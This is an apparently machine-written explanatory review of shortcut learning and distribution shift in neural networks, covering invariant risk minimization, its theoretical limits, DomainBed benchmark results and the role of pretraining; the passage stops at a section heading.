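# Does understanding a neural network's internals make it more robust to distribution shift?

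## Shortcuts, distribution shift and three kinds of remedy

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. It is a common reason why neural networks fail in use after passing their tests. A neural network classifier learns to label inputs, such as chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error, or loss, over the pooled examples. Developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back. They usually pick these at random from the same collection as the training data, so the held-back examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source. Data from another hospital or year are out-of-distribution, and accuracy on them can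 be far lower.

Many of these failures come from a spurious feature, or shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in training but not reliably after the shift. A core feature is a cue that the network is meant to use to predict the label. Some researchers try to keep networks from relying on shortcuts by changing the data or the training objective. Others look for the shortcut inside the trained network and remove it. It is not obvious that looking inside helps, because researchers who do so usually use other information as well.

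Training a network to use the intended rule requires some information from outside the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the class. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no in-distribution test can distinguish them. People want the network to use shape, but nothing in the data indicates that.

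Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define spurious features formally in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They split the input x into a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s, and write y for the label. P(x_c | y) is the same in training and test data, while P(x_s | y) differs. This definition depends on stability, whereas the informal one depends on intention, so they can classify the same feature differently. A hospital's stamp that tracked disease equally well everywhere would be core under the formal definition but a shortcut under the informal one, because doctors would not accept it as a diagnosis.

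Real cases look much like the toy example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one, and there the pooled model's AUC was lower, at 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. When the researchers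 drew samples with equal pneumonia rates at both sites, the gap between internal and external performance disappeared.

Standardizing the equipment does not remove the problem. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four scanners of the same make and model, which image tissue with laser light and ultrasound. Each scanner left its own traces of noise in the images. A network could identify which scanner had produced a patient's image even after the researchers had corrected the visible artefacts, and disease classifiers used those traces when scanner and diagnosis were correlated in the training data.

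Large language models also use shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Seven language models that answer directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, a similar benchmark whose writers set out to fool strong models, they kept 14–29%. An eighth model, which reasons before it answers, showed little difference between the two benchmarks. Memorized test items do not explain the pattern, since all eight models also kept more on newly written items in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues. The experiment shows that the cues exist and that the models can use them, but it does not measure how often the cues mislead models in ordinary use.

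### The Waterbirds task

Much of the research on remedies uses an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds), compared with half in the test set.

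For example, a training set might have 1,000 pictures, 500 of each of two kinds of bird. A group is all the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, so there are four groups.

| Group | Training pictures | Balanced test pictures | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 250 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 250 | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 250 | 0% |
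| Landbird on land | 475 | 250 | 100% |

A rule that uses only the background gets 950 of the 1,000 training pictures right (95%), and it would do equally well on any in-distribution test. On the balanced test set it gets 500 of 1,000 right, no better than chance. Average accuracy, the share of all examples a model gets right, therefore depends on the mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0% on both sets.

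The average also changes little when a model improves on the rare groups. If accuracy on both rare groups rose from 0% to 60% and accuracy on the common groups stayed at 100%, the in-distribution average would rise only from 95% to 98%.

Trained networks fall between the background rule and the intended one. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted to match the training mix, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. The network classified all the training pictures correctly, including those 56, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. The network had fitted the exceptions to the background rule without learning a rule that covered new ones.

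### Looking inside a network

A network processes an input in layers, and the vector it computes at each layer is called an activation. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations. If a probe can distinguish water backgrounds from land backgrounds using the activations at some layer, that layer encodes the background. The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space, which researchers can treat as the network's representation of "water background".

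Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + error

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector and each vᵢ is a fixed direction. The strength of unit i on this input is fᵢ(x), which is zero for most units. Each unit is called a latent, and people often label it after reading the inputs that activate it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries 64 times as large as the activation vector for a small language model. The error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, so a shortcut could survive there.

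A probe or a latent shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Ablation tests this more directly. Researchers remove a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and see whether the output changes. An attribution map instead scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network trained on portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, in which a watermark in the corner was usually bolder on the smiling ones. The network's attribution maps highlighted the watermark, in some cases without highlighting the mouth.

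### Three remedies and what they need to know

Training for invariance relies on environments, which are subsets of data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies between the two countries, but the look of a cow does not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed penalizing a network for depending on links that vary in this way. Nobody has to name the shortcut for this method to work, but someone has to record which environment each training example came from. The link must also differ between environments, an assumption that *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) states explicitly. If 95% of the birds had their usual background in every environment, the background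 would be as stable a cue as the bird's appearance.

Rebalancing changes how much each example counts. In the round-number version of Waterbirds, counting every picture from the two rare groups nineteen times gives all four groups a weight of 475, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Developers can also discard pictures from the large groups, or minimize the loss on the worst group directly, as Sagawa and colleagues did. These methods need a group label for every training example, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut and labeled each picture for it. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labeling the training set by training a first model and then giving extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. But *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) points out that methods of this sort still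 rely on validation data with many examples from the rare groups to choose their settings, so developers still need group labels for that data.

Mechanism-level intervention means finding the internal part that carries the shortcut and ablating it, or otherwise stopping the network from depending on it. This requires access to the weights and activations, which users of most commercial models lack. It also requires a judgment that the part is spurious. In SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the latents and decides which are irrelevant to the task. Other methods base the judgment on labels that mark which examples contain the shortcut, or on contrasting pairs of inputs.

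A recent method for reasoning models achieved large gains with few such pairs. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems and collected, for each model, up to 20 pairs in which it solved the original but failed the altered version. They compared the activations on the two versions, located the components that contributed most to the difference, and edited the weights to suppress it. Across five open-weight models, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points on altered problems and by 2 points on the originals. But the pairs are themselves labelled examples of the shortcut, and the researchers used further pairs to decide how many components to edit. The other methods in their main comparison also act on activations or weights, so the result doesn't show how well a method that doesn't examine the model's internals would have done with the same pairs.

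### Where behavioural methods end

A behavioural method uses inputs, outputs, labels and losses without identifying what any internal part does. A mechanism-level method identifies what an internal part represents or does, and acts on that finding. A person can know which shortcut a model uses without knowing the mechanism behind it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have an auxiliary model rewrite each input with the shortcut changed, for example by swapping the names and pronouns in a biography when the task is to predict an occupation. They then average the main model's predictions over the versions. Their method is behavioural and needs neither weights nor labelled data, but a person must name the shortcut and list its possible values.

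Invariance penalties are a borderline case. They act on the network's internal representation and may change it thoroughly, but they count as behavioural because nobody learns what any part of that representation means. Changing the internals cannot be the criterion, since every form of training does that. Barsbey and colleagues found that merely raising the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, made networks more robust to shortcuts and more reliant on core features.

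Retraining the last layer is harder to classify. Developers freeze the rest of the network and refit its final layer on a small dataset with balanced groups. This works because networks often learn the core feature even when their predictions rely on the shortcut, which Kirichenko and colleagues established partly by training simple classifiers on activations. The method draws on general knowledge of networks' internals, but developers can apply it without finding where a particular network represents the background. It is therefore behavioural too, although interpretability research deserves some of the credit for it.

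### Preventing, detecting and predicting

A method can aim to prevent failures, detect shortcuts or predict failures, and success at one aim is weak evidence of success at another. Prevention means that the model does well after the shift, detection means establishing that a model relies on a shortcut, and prediction means saying in advance which models or inputs will go wrong. Most research has gone into prevention, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes detection after training as comparatively unexplored. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) treats detection and removal as two steps, made harder because the unwanted dependencies are not known beforehand. Either can happen without the other. Rebalancing may prevent a failure in a network that nobody has examined, and an attribution map can reveal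 a network's reliance on a watermark but does not change the network.

Detecting a possible shortcut is not enough to predict failure either. The scanner traces that Bender and colleagues studied were recoverable from the images regardless of the mix of patients. When scanner and diagnosis were unrelated in the training data, the disease classifier performed consistently across all the test sets, so a warning based on the traces alone would have been a false alarm. When the two were related, the classifier did well as long as the test data preserved or strengthened the relation, and got worse as the relation weakened and reversed. Predicting that decline requires knowledge of the coming shift as well as of the model.

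The measures that developers already have do not reliably predict worst-group accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images to text. On a dataset with one shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On a dataset with two shortcuts, that correlation fell to 0.27, and the correlation with model size was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. An internal measurement that distinguished such models before deployment would be useful even if it offered no way to repair the weaker one.

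## Learning what stays the same across environments

Causal relations tend to survive a change of circumstances, and other correlations often do not. If environments differ in many ways but the label always depends on its causes in the same way, then comparing the environments should expose the stable part of the data. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure with a guarantee. They assume that some set S of the measured variables satisfies

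Y = g(X_S, ε)

in every environment. Here Y is the quantity to predict, X_S stands for the variables in the set, g is a fixed function, and ε is random noise that is independent of X_S and has the same distribution everywhere. The variables themselves may vary freely from one environment to the next. The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no environment involves tampering with Y itself.

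In invariant causal prediction, the researcher fits a regression that predicts Y from each subset of the variables and tests whether its coefficients and errors are the same in all environments. The method then lists the variables that appear in every subset that passed. If the true set of causes passes, the list can contain only true causes. So if the test wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, the list is free of false causes at least 95% of the time. Uninformative environments shorten the list without weakening this guarantee. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the list is empty and the method makes no causal claim.

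Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in cells with other genes knocked out than in unmodified cells. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. The researchers needed to know only which measurements came from which kind of experiment, not what each knockout had disturbed.

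The procedure does not carry over directly to images. The number of subsets doubles with each additional variable, and a pixel does not cause anything that a classifier needs to predict. The candidates for stable causes are features such as an animal's shape, which the network has to construct from the pixels.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a search over representations. A representation Φ turns an input into a list of features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. They ask for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment:

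minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Rᵉ is the average loss, or risk, in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The objective in the upper line favors accurate predictions, and the constraint in the lower line requires invariance. For the usual loss functions, the constraint means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every environment.

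In a small example from the same paper, a variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables puts weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y and becomes useless if something else starts to control it. The constraint rules out the regression on both variables because its weights change between environments. Invariant causal prediction would fail here because the noise in Y differs between the environments.

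The objective has two levels, since each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, and this makes it very hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

Φ is now the whole network, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its outputs. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the risk in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. If larger outputs would suit one environment and smaller outputs another, no single w is best for both, and the penalty is positive. λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

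### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, after colouring each digit red or green. They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that classifies every digit correctly by shape still matches only 75% of the labels. They then chose the colours to match the (possibly flipped) label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour therefore does better than one that relies on shape in training, but much worse in the test environment.

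| Model or rule | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (expected) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (expected) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network trained without colour, although its training did not identify colour as the shortcut. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1's settings were chosen to give the best minimum accuracy across the training and test environments together, whereas the settings for ordinary training were arbitrary. When they drew the settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss. But a developer who chose the settings using only the training environments would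 have picked a network that did notably worse on the test data than one that always outputs zero. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce a network's reliance on colour, but not how a developer would find the right settings without data from after the shift.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposes a variant called risk extrapolation. Its simpler form adds a penalty on the variance of the risks across environments to the total risk. With the same digits, a rule that uses colour alone is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule that uses shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large enough penalty therefore favours shape.

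The other form minimizes the worst weighted combination of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. With weights of 8 and −7, the colour rule has a risk of 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which is its error rate in the test environment, and the shape rule stays at 0.25. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which minimizes the loss on the worst environment, covers only mixtures without negative weights, which here means colours that match the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Risk extrapolation also favours equal risks, which are not always desirable. If one hospital's images are simply noisier, it may make the predictions for the other hospitals worse to match, and Krueger and colleagues concede that invariant risk minimization has the advantage there.

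### What too few environments leave open

*Against All Likelihood* (2026), a philosophical defence of invariance as a guide to what is true, acknowledges that the practical problem is "doubly underspecified", because developers see only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. The shortage of environments is the more serious problem, because no amount of data or computing power makes up for it.

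Several sets of features can be invariant at once. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that adding variables to the direct causes of Y preserves invariance as long as none of them is an effect of Y. The direct causes are then the smallest invariant set, but only if the environments meet two further conditions. In the simulations of *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two candidate sets remained possible with two environments, and adding a third identified the correct one. An extra variable that preserves invariance does a predictor little harm. A spurious feature that happens to look stable in the available environments is more dangerous, so *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has to assume that adding any spurious predictor would produce a visible difference between environments.

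Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments that takes in a simple model. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two kinds of features scattered around averages that depend on the label. For the core features the averages are the same everywhere. For the spurious features, of which there are d, they change with the environment. The network sees a mixture of them all. If the mixture and the representation are linear, and the number of environments is E, the result has a sharp threshold:

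- If E > d, the invariant risk minimization objective has the right solution, a predictor that uses only the core features (apart from degenerate cases).
- If E ≤ d, and no environment's averages are a combination of the others', some predictor satisfies the constraint exactly, uses spurious features and has lower training risk than the right one.

Two spurious cues can combine into a feature that satisfies the constraint. Suppose that for positive examples they average 3 and 1 in environment A, and 1 and 3 in environment B, with the same noise in both and opposite signs for negative examples. Each cue changes strength between the environments, but their sum averages 4 in both. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in A and B, and the constraint cannot exclude it. A third environment where both cues average 3 would rule out the sum, which would then average 6. Without that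 environment, using the sum improves the training objective because it carries extra information about the label, and the predictor fails wherever the cues reverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that if the spurious features are strong enough, a predictor with no core features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the right one in training.

This is a failure of the principle, at least as the objective expresses it, because it occurs even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. How much it matters depends on d. Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee for linear models required the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation. They called this pessimistic, but were reassured by problems where two environments were enough. Coloured digits are such a problem, with one spurious feature and two environments. Photographs and X-rays contain many features that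 can vary together, and few datasets come from more than a handful of sources. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), fewer environments may suffice when the spurious variation is confined to a few dimensions.

Even when the training environments are sufficient to identify every invariant predictor, they may not be sufficient to identify the best one. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies across environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, invariant risk minimization selects the predictor whose loss varies, which is the worse one wherever θ is positive. The difference in loss is small in this case, at most 0.03, but the relation between features and label is perfectly stable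 for both predictors, so invariance is no basis for preferring the safer one.

Whether an invariance found in training holds elsewhere depends on how the environments are related. Kamath and colleagues show that if the environments' probabilities are an analytic function of some underlying parameter (a strong form of smoothness), and there are finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are enough to determine all the invariant predictors. If the probabilities are only continuous in the parameter, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. A developer can rarely check which case applies. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* They associate invariant prediction with the condition that the training environments together cover every combination of core and spurious features, which nobody can verify with only a few environments.

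### What the practical penalty misses

Other failures are specific to IRMv1 and would disappear if developers could solve the original objective. Kamath and colleagues found one by reducing the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit is +1 or −1, and so is the label to be predicted. Shape is the better cue this time, matching the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

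Write a for the prediction when both bits are +1, and b for the prediction when shape is +1 and colour is −1. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the prediction. With squared loss, the penalty is zero in both environments only if

(a − b) · (0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0

along with one further equation. One way to satisfy this is a = b, which means ignoring colour, and it leads to a = b = 0.8 (or to the useless prediction of zero). The other way is a + b = 1.25, which leads to a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. That predictor depends heavily on colour and is not invariant: the best value for b is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. It escapes the penalty because IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the outputs by a common factor would help. In each environment a and b are off in ways that cancel under such a scaling.

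| Predictor | Loss, colour matches 80% | Loss, colour matches 75% | Loss, colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original invariance objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty of IRMv1 held at zero | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Of the two predictors that pass, the non-invariant one has the lower training loss, so the practical method selects it, and after the shift it does worse than ordinary training. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, makes this worse because it increases the reliance on colour. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help as long as colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each. The original objective would get this case right with any two distinct environments. These calculations apply to a perfectly optimized network. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits coloured in these proportions,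 IRMv1 lost its advantage but did about as well as ordinary training, rather than worse. Its failure was more apparent in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a result for nonlinear networks, but its implications are less clear. They construct a predictor that uses only the core features for inputs close to the training environments and acts like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. When there are many spurious features, almost all the training data lie in the region where it uses only the core features, so its penalty is tiny and it matches the right predictor on nearly every training example. In an environment even moderately far from those in training, nearly all inputs fall outside that region. If the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, the error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

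The penalty is at fault in the sense that an exact constraint would generally exclude this predictor, whose penalty is small but not zero. But telling this predictor apart from the right one would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of spurious features, so a better optimizer would not help. However, the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists and scores well, not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where each one lies.

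Exact invariance is hard to aim for with real data because random variation makes every correlation differ a little between samples, even for core features. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the match rates in three favourable environments by half a percentage point or less, the only predictor they obtained with a penalty of exactly zero always output zero. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose it.

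Some of the disappointing results come only from how researchers ran the training. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, observe that most implementations followed the original in computing every update from all 50,000 coloured digits at once. Switching to small batches raised the average accuracy of seven invariance methods from 67.0% to 68.4% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 2.5 points to 1.1. They measured accuracy over a range of test environments, because a single one can make a model look invariant when it isn't.

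### When the objective helps

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) offer the best defence of the approach in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, arguing that critics and supporters often have different kinds of shift in mind. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the full input does not. Ordinary training and invariant risk minimization then reach the same ideal predictor and need similar amounts of data, provided the model can represent that predictor.

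The picture changes if the shortcut is an effect of the label, or if a hidden factor influences both. In those cases ordinary training stays biased toward the shortcut with any amount of data. Invariant risk minimization, in the version that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, gets within a distance of √ε of the ideal predictor with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². (They later corrected an error in the proof for linear models, which left the main findings unchanged.)

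The guarantee covers linear and polynomial relations and requires enough varied environments. For a polynomial of degree p and inputs with n dimensions, the number of environments required grows like nᵖ. The guarantee therefore does not contradict the negative results of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and it does not show that the method works for a large network trained on data from three hospitals.

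Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on new versions of the coloured digits, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. When they linked colour to digit by selecting which pictures to include, which is covariate shift, neither IRMv1 nor ordinary training was clearly better. When colour depended on the label, on the label noise, or on a mixture of the two, IRMv1 did better at every training set size. IRMv1 could still be only slightly better than guessing. When colour depended on the label noise, its error rate was 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 70% for ordinary training.

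In the Waterbirds task, the bird determines the label whatever the background, so the shift between training and test pictures is a covariate shift, and this theory gives no reason to expect invariance to beat ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues' network failed because it had too few pictures of waterbirds on land to learn from. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well when people label what they see in a picture. They thought invariance could help more when the input is caused by what the model has to predict, as when it must infer a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray.

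## How invariance methods fare against ordinary training

Until 2020, researchers proposing methods for handling new environments usually chose their own datasets, network and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) ran nine algorithms under identical conditions and found that none clearly beat ordinary training. Their networks are now out of date, but researchers still use their datasets and disagree about what the result means.

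Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets with several environments each. Two are artificial sets of digits, one coloured (from Arjovsky and colleagues) and one rotated. The other five contain real pictures. In PACS, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and in Terra Incognita they are wildlife cameras in different places. The researchers hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For each hidden environment, they tried 20 random draws of each algorithm's settings. They ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

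Someone then has to pick one of the 20 draws, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for doing so is incomplete. They compared three rules:

- Training-environment validation picks the network that does best on held-back examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation hides each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the hidden ones.
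- Oracle selection picks the network that does best on examples from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have.

| Method | All datasets: training validation | All datasets: leave-one-out | All datasets: oracle | Coloured digits: training validation | Coloured digits: leave-one-out | Coloured digits: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
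| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 32.2% | 61.2% |

CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's features, and Group DRO applies the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues to environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published an extended version in 2021, with fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks, and found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. Many of the algorithms can easily tie with ordinary training because they become identical to it at some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero.

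Invariant risk minimization had one clear success, on the coloured digits with oracle selection, which chooses the settings using data from after the shift. Without that dataset, its average under oracle selection would be about 69.0%, against 70.7% for ordinary training. Under the two selection rules that a developer could follow, its advantage on the coloured digits was two points or nothing. Kamath and colleagues also found that the larger advantage depended on using data from after the shift to choose the settings.

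Invariance methods tie with ordinary training on the other datasets, which fits the theory of Ahuja and colleagues that invariance has no advantage under covariate shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels.

Even DomainBed's version of ordinary training could be improved. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept the same objective but changed other parts of the training recipe. They trained each network until its accuracy on held-back data stopped improving, then retrained it with the held-back data included. They also started from better pretrained weights, averaged the weights over the course of training, and trained the new final layer for a while before adjusting the other layers. Average accuracy on the five real datasets rose from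 64.2% to 68.9%. With the old recipe, CORAL had reached 64.5%, and the best earlier combination of methods had reached 68.1%. The main comparison does not include an invariance penalty with the new recipe, so it shows that the old baseline was weak, but not that invariance adds nothing to a strong one.

### Pretraining changes the question

A pretrained network starts from weights already trained on a large general collection. DomainBed's networks for real pictures were pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures, only about 1% of them drawings, paintings or similar. Newer networks such as CLIP, which learns to match images to captions, are pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where sketches and cartoons are common. If CLIP recognizes a sketched dog, the reason may be that it learned what stays the same across styles or that it trained on many sketches of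 dogs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by training CLIP from scratch on data they had filtered by style. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand to build a classifier that tells natural images from renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art), then used it to extract 57 million natural images from a web collection. A network trained on these alone was 17.8% accurate on renditions. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised that to 40.8% and barely changed accuracy on natural images (39.7% before and 39.0% after). The relative loss from leaving out renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures. Much of the apparent robustness to a new style therefore came from having examples of that style in the training data.

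Pretraining also determines which test pictures a network gets right after fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand). Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, scored the pictures in DomainBed's five real datasets by how closely a CLIP-type network matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning. They discarded pictures with very low scores, which were often mislabeled, and those with very high scores, which often had the label written in them, then split the rest at a fixed score.

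| Method | Well-matched pictures | Poorly matched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the network worse at pictures it could already classify, and CORAL, which matches features across environments, did not help. CLIPood did help. It keeps the network's weights and outputs close to their starting values, so its gain comes from preserving what the network learned in pretraining rather than from comparing environments. Poorly matched pictures are harder in any case, since the objects in them tend to be smaller, but CLIPood also trailed the network that had seen the test environment by 19 points on these pictures, compared with 6 on the well-matched ones. Most of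 both gaps came from the wildlife cameras. The researchers used each method's recommended settings rather than retuning them all, so small differences between methods mean little.

The benchmark results in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) are somewhat more favorable to specialized methods than the paper's summary implies. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They compared nine methods, including ordinary training, and chose all settings by validation on the training environments. They conclude that the specialized methods bring only marginal gains and that none is best everywhere.

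Their results vary a good deal by task. The best method for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound reached 78.2% accuracy, against 69.9% for ordinary training. The best for judging sentiment from video, sound and text reached 66.6%, against 65.6%. The method that was best at recognizing actions in kitchen videos with sound did worse than ordinary training at diagnosing motor faults. One of the methods, JAT, trains for invariance directly by penalizing features from which a second network can identify the environment. With several training environments, its average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than ordinary training for every dataset and combination of inputs. These gains are modest, but they are more consistent than anything in DomainBed. JAT reached 70.9% on motor faults, whereas a network trained on the test environment was almost perfect.

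### When people choose the causes

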